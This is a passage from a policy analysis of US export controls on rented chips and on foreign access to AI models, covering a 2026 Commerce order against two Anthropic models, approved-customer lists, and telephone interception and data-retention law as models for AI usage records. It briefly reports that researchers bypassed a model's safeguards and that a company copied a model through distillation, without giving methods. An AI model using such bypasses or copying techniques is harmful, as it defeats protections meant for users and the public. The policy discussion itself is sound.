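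That last category is hard to separate from API access. Suppose a developer runs its model on 10,000 rented H100s in Japan, and a Chinese company's subsidiary is one of its thousands of API customers. The developer is providing a model to a restricted company, but it's unclear how much of the computing power is "for" that company.

If BIS counts only the share the subsidiary uses, hardly any API customer would reach the threshold. Anthropic says Alibaba's copying campaign peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens and each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, the campaign would have occupied about 70 chips, fewer than a tenth of the 758 needed. If BIS instead counts the whole shared cluster, one small API customer could put the developer over the limit. BIS hasn't clearly chosen between these readings, but the first seems more sensible because the second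 would turn a control on rented chips into a control on model access.

National Law Review notes that section 744.24 doesn't cover computing power rented from a US data centre, because the chips there haven't been exported. A Chinese company's subsidiary would need a licence under this rule to rent 800 H100s in Japan, but not to rent 5,000 in Virginia. The government may have other ways to stop the Virginia rental, such as sanctions on a named company, but it wouldn't learn of the rental through this rule.

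The 2024 proposal would have covered the customer in Virginia, because it applied to American providers wherever their machines were. The two sets of rules are almost complementary:

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule, section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Apparently never finalised | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Who does the checking | US providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres |
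| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies tied to Macau or a D:5 country |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | More than 12 million TPP |
| Data centres in the United States | Covered | Not covered |
| Who holds the results | The provider or reseller | The data centre and its chip supplier |
| What the government receives without asking | Reports on very large training runs | Licence applications and reports under the recommender exemption |

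The newer rule also largely avoids the Center for Democracy and Technology's objection. The data centre gives non-content records about its customers to a chip supplier. The SCA generally allows this because the supplier is a private company, and the supplier can pass the records to BIS because it isn't the customers' computing provider. The SCA could still be a problem for an American company that runs a foreign data centre and applies for a licence itself, since the application would presumably name its restricted customers. A customer that wanted the licence would have good reason to consent to being named.

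### Can BIS regulate access without a new law?

For many years, BIS told companies that its rules didn't cover remote computing. In January 2009 it advised that a company providing computing power over a network isn't exporting anything, because it doesn't send the user any commodity, software or technology. In a narrower opinion in 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider didn't need export licences for foreign employees who might see customers' controlled data while running the network, because the provider wasn't the exporter of that data.

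BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert on the law firm Wiley's website, the bureau took a similar view of software. A foreign user who ran a program on an American server did not receive an export, as long as the user couldn't download the program or obtain its code. The alert interprets the new rule as narrowing these opinions without fully overturning them.

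BIS can defend the rule by saying that the rule still regulates chips. The bureau has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them, including for weapons programmes, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is one more use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, also defines an "in-country transfer" to include a change in an item's end use. This gives the bureau a reasonable argument even when the chips are already in the data centre and stay there.

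The argument is weaker when a data centre that received its chips lawfully signs up a new customer. The chips stay in the same racks, under the same operator, doing the same kind of calculation, and only the paying customer changes. That looks a lot like the service BIS said it didn't regulate. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule would cite that support against BIS.

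The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of controlled items over a network. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate didn't pass it before that Congress ended.

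Congress's failure to act doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm authority that an agency may already have. The House vote shows wide support for the policy, but it can't give BIS authority it lacks, because one chamber can't make law alone.

The dispute is sharper over past rentals. BIS now says some of them were already illegal under its October 2023 rule, which restricted exports of chips "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS interprets this to cover a data centre's chips if such a company buys them or uses more than half of the computing power. It says companies that violated the rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

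The bureau's conduct supports that description. In May 2025, according to Mondaq, BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If BIS thought the 2023 rule already prohibited many of these arrangements, it is odd that it didn't say so then. A company that had read the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably have believed it was following the law.

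Courts may not decide soon whether BIS can require chip suppliers to get customer records from data centres. The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or wait until BIS tried to punish it. Few chip suppliers will want to take that risk, since they need BIS licences for the rest of their business. Most will probably ask for the records, and the practice could become normal before any judge rules on it.

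## The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models

The November rule controls access to chips. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic could not tell from its records which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

### From the first letter to the models' return

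On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. Officials could have access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). The scheme was voluntary, and Mondaq notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

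Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone could use, has strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

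According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. If so, it missed the deadline for at least one customer. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute. The script logged a normal answer just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's version, in which presidential adviser David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order cut foreigners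 off from a capability they could easily get elsewhere, though officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would unlock.

A second letter, on 26 June, partly reversed the first. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter let Anthropic supply Mythos without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, probably because its users were few enough to name.

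The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Customers of the three big cloud platforms regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Lutnick attached conditions, which Anthropic accepted, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports. In its own post, Anthropic made four commitments:

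- to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Although the order restricted the models according to who was using them, none of these measures depends on knowing anyone's nationality, and the remedy changed what Fable would do for every user. However, Mondaq reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. This may leave the company better prepared for another such order.

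### Why existing records couldn't satisfy the order

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. The regulations exclude some refugees and people with asylum from the term. A French engineer with a US green card is therefore not a foreign person, but a French colleague on a temporary work visa is.

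The usual records can't distinguish those two engineers. Their API key identifies their employer, their network address suggests a city, and the payment card belongs to the finance department. Identity documents are of limited help, because a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card. If the employer bought Fable through Amazon Bedrock, AWS, not Anthropic, held even the account details.

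Suppose 500 staff at an American software company share one API key. Of these, 300 are in the United States, 120 are in Canada and 80 are in Poland. Thirty of the US staff hold temporary visas. On a strict reading of the letter, only the other 270 US staff could use Fable without a licence, and only while they were in the United States.

Blocking foreign network addresses would let through all 300 people in the US offices, including the 30 on visas. If the Canadian office reaches the internet through the company's servers in Chicago, the filter would let through 420 people, 150 of them wrongly. To do better, the company would need most of the following:

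| What the company would have to collect | Who would hold it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who can use the key | IT department | Staff share keys, and automated programs use them with nobody at the keyboard |
| Citizenship and US residence status | Human resources | Old forms miss a new green card or an expired one |
| Where each person is working | IT department, from network and travel records | A company network can make Toronto look like Chicago |
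| Which person sent each request | The company's internal assistant, if it logs users | People share log-ins, or the log doesn't exist |
| The same details for contractors | The contractors' employers | The company has to take their word for it |
| Who uses products built on the model | The company's own customers | The company may know only the name of the business |

Some of these facts are also hard to interpret. The letter covered exports to any destination, which seems to include access by an American employee working in Toronto, but Anthropic described the order as one about foreign nationals. The company would have needed legal advice on whether to block that person.

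When a rule covers every foreign person, even a small error rate can make a violation likely. In the example, 230 staff are ineligible. If each has a 1% chance of gaining access because of an outdated form, a shared log-in or a misread address, and these errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance (1 − 0.99^230) that at least one gains access. Anthropic could therefore break the order because of a mistake in another organization's personnel file.

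With more time, Anthropic could have asked each business customer to certify that only eligible people would use Fable, and to keep a log of users as proof. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Certification might work for a bank or a defence contractor that already handles controlled technology, but not for individuals with personal accounts, because Anthropic would have had to collect and check their documents itself. The only foreign users it could probably have identified that evening were its own employees.

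### Is answering a prompt an export?

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that such letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to an analysis on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

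Besides showing that the models were dangerous, the department had to show that a model counts as controlled "technology," that letting someone use it counts as a "release" of that technology, and that the risk justifies an order restricting every foreign person in the world. Lawyers have questioned all three claims.

The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mondaq notes that the letter doesn't identify the items that Fable and Mythos are required for. A model's weights fit the definition better, as Rozenshtein argues, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API. A control on weights would mainly have stopped Anthropic's foreign staff from working on the models, and some of those staff may have been needed to fix the flaw.

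The claim about release looks even weaker. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology reveals nothing and so is not a release. The bureau's older opinions on cloud computing and the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed, also support this conclusion.

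The department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. This is possible with a lot of effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good, but Anthropic would have found it awkward to rely on because it had just told the Senate that Alibaba was copying Claude through millions of its answers.

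The government's best argument may be one Rozenshtein discusses, that a particular answer can be controlled technology. An answer with instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify, and the user certainly receives it. But this would justify blocking dangerous answers, not refusing to summarise a contract for a Canadian lawyer. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers.

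The order's reach is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence provision applies to a set of named countries, whereas the order covered citizens of every US ally. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis to the concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for such a broad licence requirement. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the public-notice and interagency process that the Act requires for emerging technologies.

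A court nearly had to consider these questions. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion was building Fable into its products and lost access because it employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction.

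Legion voluntarily dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on whether API access is an export, and BIS could send another letter on the same theory. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the executive order's route.

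### Lists of approved organisations

The second letter avoided the nationality problem by approving organisations. Once a company was listed in the annex, its foreign employees could use Mythos too, so nobody had to identify individual users.

Anthropic already chose Mythos users this way, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its partners include cybersecurity firms and large technology companies. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. After the second letter, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for other partners, including foreign ones.

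OpenAI faced a milder version of the same process, without an order. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. It said publicly that it had shared these partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it handed over a list of names. But chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI got permission for a wide release on 8 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

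On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was taking over these decisions more generally. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the organisations on their Glasswing and Daybreak lists, according to a summary of CNBC's report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* quotes an official who denied this, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

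Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense. The executive order lets developers refuse, so the decision is formally theirs. But Anthropic had just lost its two newest models for nearly three weeks, and a developer aware of this may treat a request as an instruction. Altman's memo fits CNBC's account better than the official's, at least for GPT-5.6.

Outsiders can't easily check how the lists work. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the administration took the leading developers through its new framework for reviewing models, but that it doesn't plan to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

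### Lists before access, logs after it

A list of approved companies identifies which organisation is using a model more accurately than a log does, because officials can look up a company's owners, speak to its staff and read its contract before it receives a key. With a log, they have to reconstruct this information later from network addresses and card numbers. A list is much less informative about individuals. If 20 approved companies each let 1,000 employees use a model, the government has vetted 20 companies, but 20,000 people have access. Someone who steals a key from an approved company can also use the model, and only a log is likely to show it.

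A short list also makes the logs easier to use. An investigator who sees a suspicious request can go straight to one of 20 known companies instead of tracing it through the chain of resellers described earlier. Each company could have agreed to record its users as a condition of access. A short list also reduces false alarms, because there are far fewer innocent accounts to flag.

Lists make honest users wait. Mythos was unavailable for two weeks before the government approved a first set of organisations, and GPT-5.6 was cleared for wide release 12 days after its limited preview. Two weeks is a long time for a security team trying to fix a flaw before attackers find it. Logs don't delay anyone, but they help only after a request has reached the model, and an attacker may finish in an afternoon. Anthropic's 30-day store of Fable data is therefore more useful for stopping the next attempt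 to bypass the safeguards than for stopping the first.

Reviewing logs is fairer to customers in one respect, because they lose access for something their account did, whereas Legion's developers lost it because they were in Canada. But the provider keeps everyone's text, and its filters will flag some honest customers. With a list of approved customers, the people left out give up no private data, but a company can lose business to an approved competitor without learning why.

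Lists seem right for a model like Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is useful mainly to a small number of security teams. They don't suit Fable, which had reached hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). For a general-purpose model, strong safeguards and some review of logs would exclude far fewer innocent people than a list would.

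If governments use lists, they could make them fairer by publishing the criteria, answering applications by a deadline, giving reasons for refusals and allowing independent review of those refusals. The June letters provided none of this for the organisations left out, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

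## What telephone interception and data retention teach

Governments have spent more than 30 years requiring telephone companies to help the police, and they could impose similar duties on AI providers. In the United States, interception law requires carriers to be able to monitor a named customer's future calls. In Europe, data-retention laws have required carriers to store records about nearly everyone, so that investigators can look up what people did before they became suspects.

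### What American carriers must be able to do

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994 because changes in telephone technology were making wiretaps harder. The Act requires carriers to be technically able to comply when police have a court order or other legal authority for surveillance. That authority still has to come from separate laws.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American carriers. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) lists four things a carrier must be able to do:

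- intercept one subscriber's communications
- give access to "call-identifying information" that is reasonably available to it
- deliver both to the government
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the surveillance

Call-identifying information, the telephone equivalent of an activity record, is the dialling or signalling data that shows where a communication came from and where it went. The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* distinguishes it from the content of a conversation. Police can get an order for dialled numbers much more easily than one for conversations, so a carrier has to be able to deliver the numbers alone.

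Call content is hard to separate from information about whom the caller wants to reach, because the carrier's equipment handles all digits typed during a call in the same way. An account number typed into a bank's automated line is content, but a second telephone number typed into a calling-card service shows whom the caller wants to reach.

CALEA leaves such details largely to industry. Government agencies can't dictate or forbid a particular network design, and a carrier complies with the capability requirements if it follows a published industry standard. Anyone who thinks the standard is inadequate can ask the FCC to change it. The main standard, J-STD-025, specifies how carriers deliver intercepted calls and call-identifying information. According to a 1999 FCC decision, the Justice Department and the FBI wanted nine more capabilities, including access to conference calls that a suspect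 had set up. The FCC approved some of these, including a requirement to extract digits typed after a call connects. A federal appeals court sent that requirement back in 2000, partly over privacy, and the FCC reinstated it in 2002, eight years after CALEA became law.

CALEA excludes companies to the extent that they provide "information services", which it defines to include generating, storing and processing information over a telecommunications network. That describes a model API well, so CALEA almost certainly doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to build interception systems.

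In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers that run their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. It relied on a provision covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. A chatbot doesn't replace local telephone service, so Congress would probably have to change the law to cover AI providers. Police can already use CALEA to monitor a suspect's broadband connection. Because the connection to an AI service is normally encrypted, they would see when the suspect contacted the service and how much data passed, but not the prompts.

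### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024, the public learned that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The FCC says the group breached at least eight of these companies, in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. By August 2025, the FBI was warning that the campaign had reached 80 countries, according to a newspaper report cited by the FCC.

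The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A list of surveillance targets is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can show which of its agents the FBI has found.

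The Salt Typhoon hackers obtained surveillance information, but the FCC says they got into the networks through publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The public evidence doesn't establish the common claim that systems built for the police let them in. It better supports the conclusion that a breach of an ordinary network becomes much more serious if it reaches interception systems, because they hold unusually sensitive information.

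FCC rules in the Code of Federal Regulations already required any interception within a carrier's switching premises to have legal authority, the carrier's approval and action by one of its employees. These requirements protect well against a police officer who tries to intercept calls without authorization, but much less against a hacker who has taken over the employee's account.

In January 2025, five days before the administration changed, the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this requirement without basic measures such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in. It also proposed detailed security rules for a wider group of companies.

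The FCC withdrew both in November 2025. It said the Act's security duty covers only interception within a carrier's "switching premises", and only while a communication is in transit. The January ruling had tried to protect whole networks and stored data. The FCC also argued that it couldn't enforce its reading of the Act without first making formal rules. Carriers had promised to fix known flaws faster, tighten access and share more information about threats.

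The FCC's narrower reading of the Act is plausible, because the words "switching premises" must limit the duty in some way. The FCC's confidence in voluntary promises is less convincing, because the evidence it cites for better security comes largely from the carriers' trade associations. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, called the hack a "wake-up call" that showed how little incentive companies have to fix their vulnerabilities.

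Most evidence about AI use is stored data, which the FCC now says CALEA's security duty doesn't protect. A law that copied CALEA's wording would require AI companies to deliver records to the police, but not to secure the much larger store those records came from. Legislators would have to write a separate duty to secure that store.

### Europe's attempt to keep everyone's records

The European Union adopted its Data Retention Directive in 2006. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* explains that companies had to store the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication, as well as the location of mobile phones. Each country chose a retention period between six months and two years. The directive didn't cover what people said or wrote.

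The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive in 2014 and has been working out what governments may require instead ever since:

| Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|
| Digital Rights Ireland (2014) | Annulled the directive as a disproportionate interference with privacy and data protection |
| Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016) | Barred general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime; allowed targeted retention for serious crime |
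| La Quadrature du Net (2020) | Allowed general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security; allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight serious crime |
| La Quadrature du Net II (2024) | Allowed general retention of IP addresses to identify suspects in less serious cases, under strict conditions |

The court's main objection is that traffic and location data can reveal a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. A government can avoid this objection by retaining data only for certain people, places or periods. But investigators often don't know whom to target until after the crime. *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), reports that Estonia says targeting is technically impractical.

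Governments have responded differently. In *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) report that Italy in effect keeps traffic data for six years for terrorism and organised-crime cases, while Austria and Slovenia have no general retention duty. France has justified general retention by citing a national-security threat that its prosecutors say has continued since 1994. Critics argue that this turns an emergency exception into a permanent rule.

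The 2024 ruling concerned a French system for identifying people who share copyrighted files. The court accepted that an agency could use retained IP addresses to find their names, provided companies kept different categories of data in "watertight" separation so that nobody could combine them to build a picture of someone's private life. Some lawyers read this as a change of direction, and others as a narrow decision about one French agency.

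Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, took the idea further in a Belgian case. He suggested that governments could require general retention of all traffic and location data if companies truly separated the categories throughout the retention period, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He still considered the Belgian law unlawful because it didn't require that separation and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long. Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes that his opinion doesn't bind the court.

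His approach would suit AI activity records fairly well, because operators can store names, network addresses and usage separately. It offers little support for keeping everyone's prompts. In 2014, the court found that the directive had not violated the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it excluded the content of communications. A law that forced developers to store all their users' conversations could not be defended on that ground.

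The European Commission has been considering a new EU-wide retention law, but by July 2026 it had published neither a proposal nor the impact assessment that was supposed to come first. Mildebrath and González Vidal say the law's prospects have become less certain because at least one influential member state has reservations.

In June 2026, the German government sent parliament a bill that would make internet providers record which customer had which IP address and keep the records for three months (Nicolas 2026, in *Bundesregierung*). The bill was still pending on 16 November, when the Piratenpartei, a small digital-rights party, published *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), urging parliament to reject it. The party prefers "quick freeze", which means preserving data only once there is a suspicion.

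The German bill could help identify AI users without applying to AI companies. If a developer's log shows a German IP address, the internet provider could match it to a household. But the provider would have to receive the request within three months, and the address may match many customers if the developer didn't also record the port number. Even with a match, the police would know only whose connection it was, not who was using it.

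### Britain's retention notices

The United Kingdom imposes data retention duties on companies individually. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give an operator a notice to keep specified communications data for up to 12 months. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The operator can ask for a review, but it generally can't reveal that it has received a notice. The government contributes to its costs.

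Approving a notice doesn't give the police access to the data. They need a separate authorisation, usually from an independent office that handles these requests. So one official decides whether the company should keep the data, and another later decides whether an investigator should see some of it.

This would be a sensible model for AI records in one respect, because a judge could ask why a particular developer needs to keep a particular field for a year, which is a much easier question than whether all AI companies should keep everything. The secrecy is less appealing, because customers of a developer that promises to delete activity records after 30 days wouldn't know if a notice had overridden the promise.

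### Did retention help solve crimes?

Police forces can describe cases in which old telephone records identified a suspect, but there is very little statistical evidence that compulsory retention helps them solve more crimes. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police forces couldn't provide reliable figures on how many cases had depended on retained records. Courts haven't insisted on such figures. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights said it had "no doubt" that tracing telecommunications could be important for law enforcement, although no empirical data had demonstrated this.

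*Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023), a working paper by two economists at the University of Hamburg, is the best available study. It covers 147 regions in 12 European countries from 2000 to 2019. Because countries introduced retention at different times, it compares the change in crime in regions that had introduced retention with the change in regions that had not, a method called difference-in-differences.

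Suppose crime in a region with retention falls from 50 to 44 offences per 1,000 people, while crime in a similar region without it falls from 50 to 47. The researchers would attribute a fall of three offences, or 6%, to retention, because crime would presumably have fallen by the other three anyway. This works only if the two regions would have followed the same trend without retention. The researchers adjusted for differences in income, unemployment, population density, age and education.

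The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) summarises the latest version, which covers 11 countries. Property crime, including some types of fraud, was 7–8% lower two years after a country introduced retention. Violent crime didn't change significantly. Clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police solve, rose only slightly. The researchers think property crime fell mainly because potential offenders became more afraid of being caught.

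In the working paper, a more common statistical method gives nearly the opposite result, with property crime almost 5% *higher* a year after retention began. Maennig and Wilhelm have a good reason to distrust that figure. When countries adopt a policy at different times, this older method can treat places that already have the policy as an unaffected comparison group. Still, the change in direction is a reason not to rely heavily on the result. The sample is also effectively smaller than 147 regions, because retention laws apply to whole countries and the regions cover only 12 countries' policy changes. Seven of those countries introduced retention between 2007 and 2009, around the start of the financial crisis. Four of the 12 had no data on clearance rates.

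Opponents of retention have relied on simpler comparisons. *General data retention / effects on crime* (2020), an analysis by the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), compares national retention laws with crime and clearance rates. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who campaigns against retention, concludes from it that general retention had no statistically significant effect in any member state. He points out that Austria's clearance rate rose from 44% in 2015 to 52.5% in 2018, after retention had ended. But a before-and-after comparison in one country can't separate the effect of ending retention from the effects of other changes, so it doesn't show that retention was useless either.

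The studies give some support to the idea that data retention deters property crime, but very little to the idea that it helps the police solve many more cases. That is discouraging for anyone who wants AI records mainly to identify offenders. Deterrence may also work less well for AI, because a person who fears being logged can run an open model on their own computer. But clearance rates are a poor measure of what governments want from AI records. A log that helped identify one person planning a biological attack could be worth having even if it had no visible effect on national crime statistics.

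The data on police requests are more useful for deciding how long to keep records. Figures that governments gave the European Commission for its 2011 evaluation suggest that about 70% of the data police requested was no more than three months old when they first asked for it, and about 90% was no more than six months old. Keeping records for six months instead of three would therefore have covered another 20% of the requested data, and keeping them for two years would have added at most another 10%. The figures probably understate the demand for old records, because investigators seldom ask for data they know a company has deleted, but they still suggest that records are most useful in their first few months.

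### Telephone records and AI records compared

| | US interception under CALEA | European and British retention | AI usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies the user | A telephone line or internet subscription | A subscriber's name linked to a number or IP address | An account or key, which may belong to a reseller |
| Separating content from activity | Required, but difficult for some dialled digits | Retention laws exclude content | Easy to store separately, though safety labels blur the line |
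| Who triggers access | An agency with legal authority; a carrier employee then activates the interception | Usually the police, by requesting stored data | The police, or the developer after its own system flags a user |
| Who reviews it | A judge | A court or independent body in most EU countries; in Britain, a commissioner approves the notice and usually an independent office approves access | A judge for most police access to content; often nobody outside the company for its own reviews |
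| Whether the user is told | Usually after a wiretap ends, but not after the collection of dialled numbers alone | EU case law requires notice once it can't harm the investigation; practice varies | Depends on the company's policy and any secrecy order |
| Who pays | Mostly carriers; the government paid for some older equipment | Varies; Britain contributes to costs | The provider, and indirectly its customers |
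| What a breach exposes | Calls and the names of surveillance targets | Contacts, movements and internet addresses | Potentially questions, documents, code and health details |

The comparison works best for activity records. A telephone company's subscriber file and a developer's billing file serve much the same purpose, and both can lead investigators to the wrong person when someone borrows a phone or steals an API key. Internet providers face a problem similar to the reseller problem when customers share an IP address, so European police agencies want them to keep port numbers.

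AI providers could also copy some of the procedures. Requiring an employee to approve each disclosure makes it harder for an agency to search the system directly. A published technical standard would let a court in one country understand a log from another, and companies would know what they had to build. Relying on industry to write the standard can lead to disputes. Under CALEA, carriers and the FBI spent years arguing over what the standard had left out.

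Such a standard would be easier to introduce for AI. CALEA had to work for a large number of carriers, many of them small, but a few developers and cloud providers handle much of the traffic to frontier models. If those companies adopted one, it would cover most legitimate use within months.

That concentration also makes a breach worse. If a developer has 100 million users who each send ten prompts a day, and it keeps prompts for 30 days, a thief could find 30 billion of them. If a law required the developer to keep them for a year, it would hold 365 billion. Salt Typhoon had to break into at least eight American companies, but someone who broke into one large AI developer could get the private questions of users all over the world.

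### What a prompt reveals

A telephone call record might contain 100 characters, while the invented request in the earlier log example had 6,214 input tokens, or roughly 25,000 characters. A dialled number can show that someone called a cancer clinic, and an investigator can guess why, but a prompt may contain the diagnosis, the patient's name and a question about how to tell the children.

The rules for content and for activity records should differ more for AI services than for telephones. Investigators can learn a lot from telephone records of who called whom. In AI records, the other party is always the model, so there is no network of contacts to map. A government that collects only activity records from AI services will protect users better than one that also collects content. But it will learn less than it would from telephone records, so officials may be tempted to ask for the prompts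 as well.

Safety labels create the same kind of difficulty as digits typed after a call connects. A developer might store the label "possible biological weapons request" beside the time and account number. A classifier produced that label by reading the prompt, so it reveals something about what the user wrote, even though it looks like an activity record because it is a short code in a log. Legislators should treat such labels as content, because otherwise a law that let police obtain all non-content records on weak grounds could give them a summary of everyone's conversations.

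Telephone carriers also don't normally listen to calls, so most telephone surveillance starts with a suspicion that the police already have. AI developers check prompts for misuse, so a developer can raise the first suspicion by flagging an account, and its staff may read the conversation before any judge is involved. CALEA and European retention law provide little guidance on this, because their safeguards apply mainly when the government requests access.

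### When the target is behind a reseller

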